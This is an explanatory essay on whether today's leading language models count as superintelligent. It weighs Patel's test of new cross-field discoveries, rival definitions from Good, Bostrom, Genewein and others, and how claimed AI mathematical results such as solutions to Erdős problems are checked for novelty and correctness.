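# Are today's leading language models superintelligent? How to judge, and which minimum tests they fail

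## The question and the proposed minimum test

Superintelligence usually means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system about as capable as a human across most intellectual tasks, though definitions of both vary. Some people say that today's leading language models are already superintelligent. A common reply is that a superintelligent system would at least find new and useful connections between fields of knowledge without much human direction, and that present models do not.

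That reply combines a test with a claim about how the models do on it. Many people accepted the claim in early 2025, but the mathematical results of 2026 have made it much harder to defend. We need to describe the test before we can judge the claim.

### Language models, agents and harnesses

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes the class by naming its best-known products: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. A frontier model is one of the most capable language models at a given date. This group changes quickly, and Claude 2, which belonged to it in the summer of 2023, no longer does.

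Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a passage of text. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the right token becomes slightly more probable. Repeating this over a large part of the written record teaches the model an enormous number of facts, along with skills that good prediction requires. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel two examples in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. Completing "two plus two equals" requires arithmetic, and continuing a story in which Chuck removes an object from a room while Mary is away requires keeping track of what Mary still believes.

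Amodei added that developers can forecast a larger model's average prediction error, sometimes to several significant figures, but not when a specific ability such as arithmetic will appear. Somebody therefore has to test whether a model will make discoveries, because nobody can predict it from a training curve.

In a further stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards the attempts that succeed. This works best on checkable problems, whose proposed solutions people or computers can test quickly and reliably, such as writing a program that comes with tests or a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a mathematical argument. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel that the models do pretty well at tasks for which someone can supply a good feedback loop and struggle with other tasks. Much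 of this training teaches models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The steps matter because the network does only a fixed amount of computation per token, so a long calculation has to build on text that the model has already written.

An agent is a model working in a loop: it issues a command, such as running a program or searching the web, receives the result, and issues the next command. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and Willison (2026) describes how agent systems that are running out of room summarise everything so far and continue from the summary. The quality of the harness can change results considerably. Trenton Bricken, also of Anthropic, recalled on Patel's *AMA* episode that a colleague reworked the memory component Claude was using to play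 Pokémon and very quickly improved on the original. A bare model's failure is therefore weak evidence about how the same model would perform in a better harness, and the people who built an elaborate harness deserve part of the credit for the results.

### The four parts of the test

The minimum test is whether a system produces new, useful connections between fields without substantial human direction. It has four parts:

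- The connection is new. Nobody had published it before the model's training cutoff (the date after which nothing published is in its training data), and the model did not find it by searching.
- It is useful. People who work on the subject can build on it, or at least had wanted the answer.
- It runs across fields, joining bodies of knowledge that specialists normally keep apart.
- The system got there without substantial human direction. Human direction covers choosing the problem, suggesting the approach, steering, selecting among attempts, and checking.

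None of these criteria is precise. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) argues that a correct new result is fairly easy to get, since anyone can produce one by combining a few well-known facts. Finding a result that matters is hard, and researchers judge what matters partly by taste and fashion. "Substantial" is also vague. Someone always has to start the system, and even "find something important" is an instruction, though a very minimal one.

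### Patel's question

The cross-field part of the test comes from Patel. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* (8 August 2023), he asked Amodei what he made of models having memorised practically all of human knowledge without making "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel said a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and see that this suggested a cure.

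Amodei granted most of this. He saw an ordinary kind of creativity in the models but no big discoveries, and he thought this was because they were not yet skilled enough. He said he had no real answer for why their advantage in knowledge had not already made up for it. He expected biology to suit them, because discovery there depends on knowing a great many things, and he thought they were "just on the cusp" of putting those things together.

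In February 2025, *Dwarkesh's Question*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raised the question again. The post's author had quipped in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections but nobody had asked them. He was now less sure, and relayed Patel's report that no good answers had come in. Patel also put the question to the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, and returned to it on the *AMA* episode. By then he had an example. Don Swanson had connected two things that were already known, the effects of magnesium deficiency on the brain and what doctors see in the brain during a migraine. He noticed that they matched and inferred that magnesium supplements might help. According to Patel, they did.

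### Wyeth's claim and the replies

On 13 February 2025, Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, wrote in *My model of what is going on with LLMs* (Wyeth, 2025) that language models had never done anything important. He said they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". In a footnote, he excluded narrow systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting how proteins fold, because he did not think their successes had much to do with general intelligence. He attributed the language models' failure to their training, but withdrew part of that explanation when a commenter corrected it.

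A commenter asked Wyeth to imagine that by the following winter a model had become the main contributor to a paper in theoretical physics or pure mathematics. Wyeth answered that this would completely change his mind if the result was true and at least somewhat interesting.

Abram Demski, another participant in the discussion, had heard a story that did not fit with "zero". A chemist could not get one step of a synthesis to work and found nothing online. He asked a language model, which gave a plausible explanation of the problem and suggested a modified set-up, which worked. Even knowing the answer, the chemist could not find anyone describing it. Demski posted a question asking readers to confirm the rumour or supply better examples, and the replies were mixed.

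Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, reported that OpenAI's o1-pro model had produced a striking idea about why the immune system's T cells become exhausted when they fight tumours. The idea borrowed from battle royale video games, which Unutmaz had suggested in his prompt, so the model did not independently make the kind of leap Patel wanted. Readers also pointed out that Unutmaz was a known enthusiast and that nobody had yet shown the idea to work.

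Google's AI co-scientist gave a team of biologists five hypotheses, one of which matched a finding they had already verified but not yet published. A sceptic replied that if someone already knows the answer, at least one of five guesses is likely to sound like it. This objection seems hasty, because five guesses at a hard problem with an easily recognised answer will normally all be wrong. A stronger objection is that the team had published a related finding and had given it to the system.

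FunSearch, a DeepMind system, is the firmest case on the list because anyone can check the result. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, chosen so that no three lie on a line. Mathematicians were already interested in the problem. FunSearch had a language model write millions of programs, ran them, and built new ones from the best, until a few of the programs produced a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. Wyeth objected that the model was only a program generator inside a larger system, and that the system had not produced more theorems since. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, made a similar complaint about any design that pairs a model with an automatic checker. A random number generator attached to a program that recognises primes will find new primes, but nobody would call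 the generator clever.

The last case is a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez. Language models suggested an interesting conjecture for it and then a proof. Ghrist, Gould and Lopez had already proved the result themselves, but the models' proof, which they picked out from many wrong ones, was more elegant. Wyeth said the example shifted his view slightly. One reader defended it, arguing that mathematicians also think up half-baked ideas and discard most of them, so when a model generates the ideas and a person discards the bad ones, the insight belongs to both. The same reader warned that if observers credit the human with everything until a model can do the entire job, the change will look sudden even though it was gradual.

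In late October 2025, eight months after his post, Wyeth had still not changed his mind. He listed the reasons why reports of a model proving an important conjecture had so far always disappointed him: the model had only written code to enumerate cases or improve a bound; an expert had worked with it so long that no one could tell which of them had directed the work; the result was not new; humans soon matched or improved it; or nobody seemed to care. These complaints cover novelty, usefulness and human direction, but not whether a result spans more than one field. A model could therefore satisfy Wyeth with a good theorem inside one branch of mathematics without answering Patel's question.

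Someone in the discussion around Demski's post objected to the question "has it ever happened?", since even a stopped clock is right twice a day. They thought it better to ask whether there is any way to get a model to generate and recognise real scientific insights by itself, at least as often as human scientists do. This test is much stricter because the system has to pick out its own good ideas from the bad ones, which the human authors did in the Ghrist case, and has to succeed regularly rather than once. Demski fairly replied that Wyeth had claimed it had literally never happened, so a single example would count against him. But the stricter test is more natural for superintelligence, since a system far better than the best scientists should have at least as many good ideas as they do.

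### The argument in premises

Written out, the reply to the superintelligence claim runs as follows.

1. A superintelligent system is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.
2. Finding new, useful connections between fields is intellectual work, and the best human researchers sometimes do it without anyone directing them.
3. Frontier models have more of the written record in memory than any person, and even a moderately intelligent person with such a memory would notice connections of this kind.
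4. So a superintelligent system with that memory would produce such connections without substantial human direction.
5. Present frontier models do not produce them.
6. So present frontier models are not superintelligent.

The last step is valid, since it has the form "if S then C; not C; therefore not S". The step to (4) is a little looser, because "nearly all" allows exceptions and a defender could say that discovery across fields is one of them. Few would want to, because it is hard to call a system superintelligent if it can't do one of the things people most value intelligence for. The quip that nobody had asked the models points to another gap. A system has not failed at such a search if nobody has set it to work on one, so (5) needs evidence from serious attempts. Kokotajlo told Patel in 2025 that people had mostly not made any.

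Under this argument, passing the test is necessary for superintelligence, so failing it after a fair try counts against the models being superintelligent. Passing would not prove that they are, because Swanson, an able human working alone, made a new, useful connection across fields.

Passing should still shift opinion somewhat. If superintelligence guarantees a pass, Bayes' rule gives

P(S | C) = P(S) / P(C),

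where S stands for "the system is superintelligent" and C for "it passes". Take someone who gave S a probability of 5% and thought a pass as likely as not (both numbers are invented). On seeing a pass, that person should move to 10%. The less expected the pass, the larger the move, but most of the doubt remains, because systems well short of superintelligence can pass too. Amodei had described one reason for caution back in 2023. He had once expected machines to cross the range of human ability more or less all at once, and found instead that models might be near superhuman at writing a page without the letter E while making silly mistakes on simple theorems. Many writers call this unevenness "jagged" ability.

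The same distinction explains why a test for superintelligence can be one that most people fail. Such a test compares a system with the best humans, and some of them pass. A commenter under Wyeth's post objected that almost no humans have made an important discovery either, which is a good objection to a test for AGI but not to one for superintelligence.

### Would a person with that memory notice?

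Patel's question relies on a premise about memory that is weaker than it looks. Alexander replied that people already have a good deal memorised and do not notice the connections in it. Fluent English speakers know the words "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps", but hardly any of them see that these share a root to do with luck until they read it in an etymological dictionary, and then it seems obvious. A proposed link is easy to check but hard to think of, because there are so many candidates. Among n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a vocabulary of 30,000 words contains about 450 million. Doubling what someone knows roughly quadruples the pairs, so a bigger memory holds more discoveries but also makes each one harder to find.

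Patel disagreed and cited David Anthony, who noticed that languages across India and Europe share words for "wheel", "cart" and "horse". Since these technologies are only about 6,000 years old, Anthony inferred that the languages descend from a single group of people. Genetic evidence supported him roughly a decade later. Alexander answered that Anthony was a genius who had thought about the problem for years. Both can be right, because the case shows that people do make such connections but gives no reason to expect them from a moderately intelligent person with a very large memory.

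Two cases from mathematics differ on whether missing knowledge was the obstacle to a proof. *it's in the literature* retells the story of Thomas Royen, a retired statistician from the pharmaceutical industry. While brushing his teeth, he realised that he could combine a couple of formulas, both quite standard in his field, to prove a general theorem that had a famous unsolved problem, the Gaussian correlation inequality, as a special case. Other statisticians had the same formulas available, but that was not enough for them to find the proof. In the second case, knowledge was what was missing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The QMA Singularity* that a function GPT-5 suggested for one of his proofs "should have" been obvious to him and his co-author, and would have been had they known more or spent longer with the literature.

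People with extraordinary memories could provide a direct test, and Bricken brought up two. Kim Peek remembered everything he read but had serious difficulties in other parts of life, and the other person's perfect memory was itself debilitating. Neither case supports Patel's argument, but because both people had impairments, they can't show what a healthy person who knew the same facts would do.

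So the claim about a moderately intelligent person is unproven and probably too strong. The minimum test doesn't need it, since by (2) the best researchers make such connections, and a superintelligent system has to match them. But Wyeth's more ambitious inference depends on that claim. Wyeth argued that because the models know so much more than any human, their failure shows that they lack some kind of mental function altogether. If ordinary people who know the facts also miss the connections, failure on this test is much weaker evidence of a missing function.

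### Why the question is live in December 2026

Wyeth's "zero" is now very hard to defend. Goedecke, who in 2025 could find few good ideas that had originated with language models, describes in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries* (2026) how one or two disputed proofs a year became a flood. In March the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (reprinted in Willison 2026). A writer for the Mathematical Association of America called an AI solution to an 80-year-old problem of Paul Erdős a real mathematical discovery. These results are all in mathematics, where proofs can be checked, and a solved problem is not necessarily a bridge between fields or a result that a system reached undirected. Patel was still asking about bridges in 2026, when he gave a chapter of his interview with Grant Sanderson,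 who makes mathematics videos, to whether AI can find the hidden ones.

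## Choosing a definition of superintelligence

The argument against calling present models superintelligent started from a loose definition, which writers make more precise in different ways. Some compare the machine with one brilliant person, others with an entire research field, and they disagree about how many weaknesses it may have. A model could therefore be superintelligent by one definition and fall far short of another. The minimum test also follows from only some of these definitions.

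### Better than any person

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good inferred that an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

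Good's definition is strict. "All" allows no exceptions, so a machine fails if some person is better at even one intellectual activity. "Any man" means that the human opponent changes with the task. The machine has to beat the best chess player at chess and the best geometer at geometry, even though no single person is both.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom relaxed this a little in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and listed scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. "Practically" allows a few weaknesses, but it would be odd to count scientific creativity as one of them when Bostrom named it. His 1998 wording is therefore the most direct support for the minimum test.

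Bostrom's definition leaves open what the system is made of and whether it is conscious. A network of computers could qualify, which matters for language models because people often run many copies together inside one harness. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not think they were intellects, and they are worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

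*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes the shorter version from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which requires a mind to think far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". This version omits the list of fields, so a defender of present models has slightly more room to call discovery an exception. The book also describes higher levels, including one at which a machine matches the combined intellectual ability of all humanity and another, which Bostrom calls strong superintelligence, at which it vastly exceeds it.

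Bostrom's book describes three ways a system could get so far ahead. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.

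A speed superintelligence should pass the minimum test even if none of its individual thoughts is beyond a person. A good researcher's mind running at a thousand times normal speed would do a thousand years of reading and thinking in one year, and Don Swanson needed only a fraction of one career to find the link between magnesium and migraine.

Collectives are harder to judge, because a group can be clever in one way and ordinary in another. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group page on Bostrom's book, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a branch of the retailer Target. The company reacts at least as quickly as an individual would, but it does no new thinking at that moment. Its intelligence went into the procedures and incentives that put an employee there, which may have taken months or years to work out.

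*Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with a series of levels. It grades how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers, so a chess program can reach the top grade for performance and still count as narrow. The levels still compare systems with individual people. A "Competent AGI" is about as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks, and a system at the top level outperforms every human across a wide range of them.

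The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, uses a similar standard in its petition to halt the development of superintelligence. According to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the petition concerns AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person separately or everybody working together. MIT professor Max Tegmark told CBS that a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people combined would certainly count, which leaves open whether a weaker system would.

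### Better than a research field

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a much higher bar. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Cole Wyeth, who made the "precisely zero" claim in 2025, is one of its fourteen authors.

They say a superintelligent system should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in at most a tenth of the time. For example, 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 years of work, and the system would have to do better within one year. If expert work simply added up, the system would have to be at least 200,000 times as productive as one expert. Real groups lose a lot of effort to duplication and coordination, so the true factor would be smaller, but still very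 large.

The experts in this comparison may use only the technology of 2010. Without a limit like this, the experts' performance would keep rising as their tools improved, and a large enough group could in principle build a superintelligence and have it do the task. Genewein and colleagues also considered defining a system as superintelligent if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They rejected this definition partly because it might be even harder to satisfy, and partly because it could suggest that people had become obsolete, when people would still have to decide which results were worth having.

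Like Bostrom's 1998 paper, Genewein and colleagues allow a superintelligence to be a collective. It can consist of millions of copies running in parallel, as copies of today's language models do. They exclude AlphaFold and AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

A system could clearly outperform every living person and still fall short of this bar. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and ASI. Two people can therefore agree on everything a model has done and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent, because one compares it with the best living mathematician and the other with all mathematicians working together.

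No one can run the full comparison. The closest substitute is to test a system on an old open problem that many specialists have tried hard to solve, because their failure shows the limits of what their field could do over a long period. A problem that hardly anyone attempted provides much weaker evidence, however long it stayed open. Even a solution to a heavily studied problem is evidence about only one field, while the definition covers virtually all of them.

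### Noah Smith's lower bar

In March 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith argued for a much more generous standard in *Superintelligence is already here, today*. He wrote that the popular idea of intelligence a hundred years ago probably included fast calculation and memorisation. After computers became far better than people at both, people began to use the word "intelligence" for whatever machines still could not do, such as holding a conversation or recognising patterns.

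Smith thinks language models have now filled that gap. They handle language, concepts and patterns at roughly human level and keep the memory and speed that computers already had. An AI system can read an entire scientific literature in a few minutes and extract many of its basic conclusions. It can be an expert in every subject at once, and work on a proof without eating or sleeping. No person can do these things, so Smith concludes that the systems are already superintelligent.

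He grants that people are still better than AI at some tasks, but notes that other animals are also better than people at some tasks. Chimpanzees have better working memory than we do, and his rabbit can tell sounds apart more finely than he can, yet nobody concludes that humans aren't intelligent. He also thinks AI may never get much better than the most thoughtful people at taste and judgement, because humans may already be close to the limit there.

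One objection is that a calculator would pass a similar test. It beats every human at arithmetic, as Bostrom pointed out in 2014, so if being superhuman at some mental tasks were enough, superintelligence would have arrived decades ago. But Smith's argument also requires general ability. He says that computers' older abilities were very powerful but very narrow, and he thinks language models supply the general ability that calculators lack.

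A person using a fast computer and a search engine in 2021 is a harder case for Smith. Together they also combined human-level language and judgement with machine memory and speed, yet few people would have called the combination superintelligent. The main difference from a language model is that the person had to do the reading, which was slow, and could keep only a little of it in mind. Smith's claim therefore depends on how much a system gains when no human has to do the reading. If the gain is large, new links between distant literatures should be among the first results, so finding few of them would suggest that fast reading combined with human-level judgement is less useful than it sounds.

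Smith's history explains a real habit, but it does not show that anyone has raised the standard for superintelligence. Good had already written that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while humans had the advantage in imagination. Even so, his definition required a machine to be far ahead of humans in every intellectual activity.

Part of the present disagreement is about what "superintelligent" means. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News in September 2026 that today's systems are "nowhere near" matching the general capabilities of humans. Smith's view is less opposed to hers than it sounds, because he also thinks that people keep an advantage at some things. But he doesn't think a system has to overtake people at everything to count as superintelligent.

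### The Legg-Hutter score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the authors of *From AGI to ASI*, had proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence in 2007. They treat intelligence as the ability to do well across all tasks that a computer could in principle simulate. An agent π acts in an environment μ, which responds to each action and hands out rewards. The score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

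where the sum runs over all computable environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Simple environments therefore count for more. One with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

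Nobody can calculate this number, because the list of environments is infinite and, more fundamentally, because no program can compute K for every environment. Suppose one could. A programmer could then write a second program that goes through environments one by one and runs the first whose K is above a million. This second program might be only a few thousand bits long, including the part that computes K, yet it would produce an environment that supposedly needs more than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

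K can be approximated only from above. Any program that produces an environment gives an upper limit for K, and therefore a lower limit for the environment's weight. AIXI, a theoretical agent that by construction gets the highest possible score, can't be computed either. Genewein and colleagues describe algorithms that approach AIXI from below and improve with more computing power. The brute-force versions are of little practical use because steady gains require very rapidly growing amounts of computing power.

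Genewein and colleagues use the score mainly to support the idea that intelligence comes in degrees. It gives no cut-off above which a system is superintelligent. It is also an average, so an agent can do badly at scientific discovery and make up for it elsewhere. An environment detailed enough to contain a laboratory presumably needs a far longer program than a guessing game does. Every ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024, so scientific research could contribute almost nothing to the total.

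The weights also depend on the programming language. Changing the language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, a difference theorists often ignore. But a 20-bit change would alter an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of language may matter in practice. They also mention restricting the score to tasks of current and future human interest. This would make the score far more relevant to a dispute about language models, but somebody would have to choose the tasks, and a hard restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

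### Margin and coverage

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) offers a measure that an evaluator could calculate. The scale is named after Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they can use. It runs from fixed automation at level 0 to full AGI at level 4 and superintelligence at level 5.

The evaluator sorts a large set of tasks into families, such as programming or planning, and gives the same tasks to the system and to groups of human experts under the same constraints. (The best existing automated system can stand in for the experts.) Each attempt receives a quality score between 0 and 1. The margin for a family F is

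m(F) = (q_A − q_H) / (s / √n),

where q_A is the system's average quality, q_H is the experts' average, n is the number of tasks, and s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences. The system covers a family if its margin reaches a threshold fixed in advance, for which Chojecki suggests 2. Coverage is the share of families that the system covers.

Here is an example with five families of 25 tasks each, so that √n = 5. All the figures are invented.

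| Task family | System | Experts | Difference | s | Margin | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing proofs | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Programming | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Reviewing literature | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Planning experiments | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.0 | No |
| Linking separate fields | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.25 | −4.0 | No |

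For proofs, the standard error is 0.25/5 = 0.05, and the margin is 0.20/0.05 = 4. The system covers three of the five families, so its coverage is 0.6. Chojecki requires coverage of at least 0.95 for superintelligence, so a system must cover all five families to qualify.

With twenty families, a system could fail one and still have a coverage of 0.95. If it failed cross-field research, it would meet the coverage requirement but fail the minimum test. Chojecki prevents this by also requiring the margin to reach the threshold in every family. That makes the coverage requirement redundant, and he says he keeps it only as a reminder.

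The margin's weakness is that it measures how sure we can be that the system is better, rather than how much better it is. The system's advantage in reviewing literature is smaller than its advantage in programming, but the margin is larger because the differences vary less. In planning experiments, the system is ahead by 0.03. If the evaluator ran 100 tasks instead of 25 and the averages and spread stayed the same, the margin would rise from 1 to 2, and that tiny advantage would count as superhuman, even though Good and Bostrom asked for a machine that is far ahead.

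The result also depends on how the evaluator sorts the tasks. If the evaluator puts the 25 field-linking tasks into one family with 75 proof tasks, with the same averages and spreads as in the table, the system's average advantage in the merged family is 0.10 and its margin is about 3.3, so it covers the family. The results then no longer show the system's worst weakness, although its performance hasn't changed.

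Coverage is only one of six conditions for level 5. The system must also keep improving itself without strong signs of diminishing returns, coordinate well with other agents, estimate probabilities accurately, deliver work cheaply, add new tools on its own, and raise its overall score by two fixed steps above full AGI. Some of these conditions have little to do with whether a system is smarter than people, so a brilliant but expensive system would not reach level 5.

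Chojecki also proves that a weaker self-improving system must eventually reach level 5. The proof assumes, among other things, that every margin still below the threshold keeps growing at or above some fixed rate. It follows easily from this assumption that every margin reaches the threshold, but the theorem gives no reason to think that real systems satisfy the assumption.

### Does intelligence have a single scale?

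Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the difficulty of sorting and weighting tasks is a fundamental problem, and they reject the idea that AI progresses from below human level, through human level, to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many kinds of goal and environment, and nobody has a non-arbitrary way to list and weigh them. Two models of general intelligence that are about equally plausible might therefore give the same system very different scores.

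Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect machine intelligence to be "strange", mixing abilities far beyond ours with mistakes that few people would make. An image classifier may recognise objects under a huge range of conditions and still confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. Optical illusions fool humans, and we don't treat that as proof that we lack general intelligence. They conclude that a bizarre failure on one task does not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. By the same reasoning, we can't infer that a system has broad abilities from a high score on an IQ test.

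This is a serious problem for any single score, including the Legg-Hutter score, but less so for Good's definition. A system that beats every person at every task has a higher average score under any positive weights, so we don't need to agree on them. The weights matter when the system is better at some tasks and a person is better at others. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a system scores 9 for proofs and 4 for judgement, while a person scores 6 for both. With equal weights, the system wins by 6.5 to 6. If judgement counts three times as much as proofs, the person wins by 6 to 5.25.

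Definitions with "nearly all" or "virtually all" are in between. They don't need exact weights when the exceptions are trivial, but someone still has to judge which exceptions are trivial. Being unable to recognise a smell probably is, but most people who use the word "superintelligence" would not say the same of being unable to discover anything new.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument therefore still allows the minimum test to be used to judge whether a system is better than people at nearly everything. It counts against using the test to show that a system is unintelligent or generally less intelligent than us. They would not be surprised if a system failed, because they expect machines to keep some weaknesses relative to us for as long as their architecture differs from ours. They therefore think a system that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual tasks is much less likely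 than one that keeps some weaknesses.

Another challenge comes from Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, co-written by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They think even humans are specialists, who are good at what mattered for survival and don't notice how much lies outside it. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, yet it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays far better than he does. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had objected that brains are extremely general, because with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

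Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system has it if it can learn to exceed humans at any task that humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would judge a system more by how quickly it learns new skills than by what it can already do when tested. They accept using different specialised systems for different jobs, and don't think the same AI should both predict protein structures and do the laundry.

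Their case against the Legg-Hutter score relies partly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which doesn't apply here. The theorem says roughly that no learning method beats the others when averaged equally over all possible problems. The Legg-Hutter score gives simple environments more weight, and under that weighting some agents are better than others. They are right that no finite machine can be strong at everything computable, but a scale can be useful even if no machine can reach the top of it.

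Judging models by adaptability would change what counts as failing the minimum test. A model that has never connected two fields might learn to do so with practice, so one poor result would not be enough to fail it. An evaluator would have to give it a fair chance to learn the work, then compare its progress with that of people learning the same work. Goldfeder and colleagues leave a large question open by not defining which tasks outside the human range are useful enough to count.

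### What each definition implies for the minimum test

The table compares the definitions. In the last column, "follows" means that a system could not satisfy the definition and still fail the test.

| Definition | What it requires | What evidence would settle it | Does the minimum test follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Far better than any person at every intellectual activity | Comparison with the best person at each activity; one clear loss refutes the claim | Yes |
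| Bostrom, 1998 | Much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity | Comparison with leading people in many fields, with original research among them | Yes, on any natural reading |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest | The same, plus a judgement about which weaknesses are minor | Yes, unless discovery across fields counts as a minor exception |
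| Morris and colleagues, top level | Outperforms every human across a wide range of tasks | A broad set of tests with the best human results for comparison | Only if the range includes research across fields |
| Genewein and colleagues | Outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts on virtually all tasks, in a tenth of the time or less | Repeated success where whole fields have tried and failed, in nearly every domain | Yes, with the same possible exception; the definition requires far more than a pass |
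| Future of Life Institute, as quoted by CBS News | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Broad comparison with the best people, after deciding whether "all humans" means individuals or everyone together | Yes, with the same possible exception |
| Smith | Roughly human-level language and reasoning joined to machine memory and speed | Tests of ordinary reasoning, and of how much of a literature the system can really use at once | No, though Smith expects large scientific gains |
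| Legg-Hutter score | High average reward over all computable environments, with no cut-off for superintelligence | Nothing, exactly, because nobody can compute the score; approximations give partial evidence | No, because good results elsewhere can outweigh the failure |
| Chojecki, level 5 | A statistically clear margin over experts in every task family, plus five further conditions | A fixed set of tasks that experts and the system both attempt | Only if research across fields has a family of its own |
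| Goldfeder and colleagues | Can learn to exceed humans at any human task, and can learn useful tasks beyond human reach | Measurements of how fast the system learns work that is new to it | Only after the system has had a fair chance to learn |

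## Checking that a result is new and correct

Whichever definition we choose, a discovery counts in a model's favour only if it is new and correct, and the minimum test also requires it to be useful. An evaluator can check this in four steps:

1. Search the literature for the result, and for older results that imply it.
2. Find the earliest date on which any trace of it became public, and compare that date with the model's training cutoff.
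3. Check that the result is correct.
4. Ask specialists whether it matters.

Skipping a step is risky because a bad claim can do well on the others. A theorem copied from an old paper is usually correct and may well be important, so only a search of earlier work will show that it isn't new.

### Searching the literature

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom objected right away. "Open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published work that he had missed. OpenAI researchers deleted most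 of their posts about the claim and admitted the mistake.

Part of the trouble was the phrase "found solutions", which can mean working out a proof or finding one in a journal. A model that finds a published proof has not discovered it, but the search is still useful because papers on the same problem may be scattered and use different terms. The mathematician Terence Tao thought saving time on literature searches was the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

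Tao's list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems distinguishes solutions with no known precedent from those that turned out to resemble published work, and it separately lists existing results that AI found in the literature. Readers of Bloom's site help with this sorting by posting older papers in the discussion under each problem. An entry can be reclassified when someone finds a precedent.

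The first widely accepted new proof came in January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, solved Erdős problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. Tao said that the systems had done this more or less on their own, after some feedback on a first attempt, and that nobody had found the result in the literature. He also said that similar results with similar proofs existed, and that people first had to work out what Erdős meant to ask. Storyboard18's *OpenAI’s latest model shows breakthroughs in solving longstanding math problems* reported that several other problems had moved from open to solved with some credit to AI, though in some cases the model had only found earlier research.

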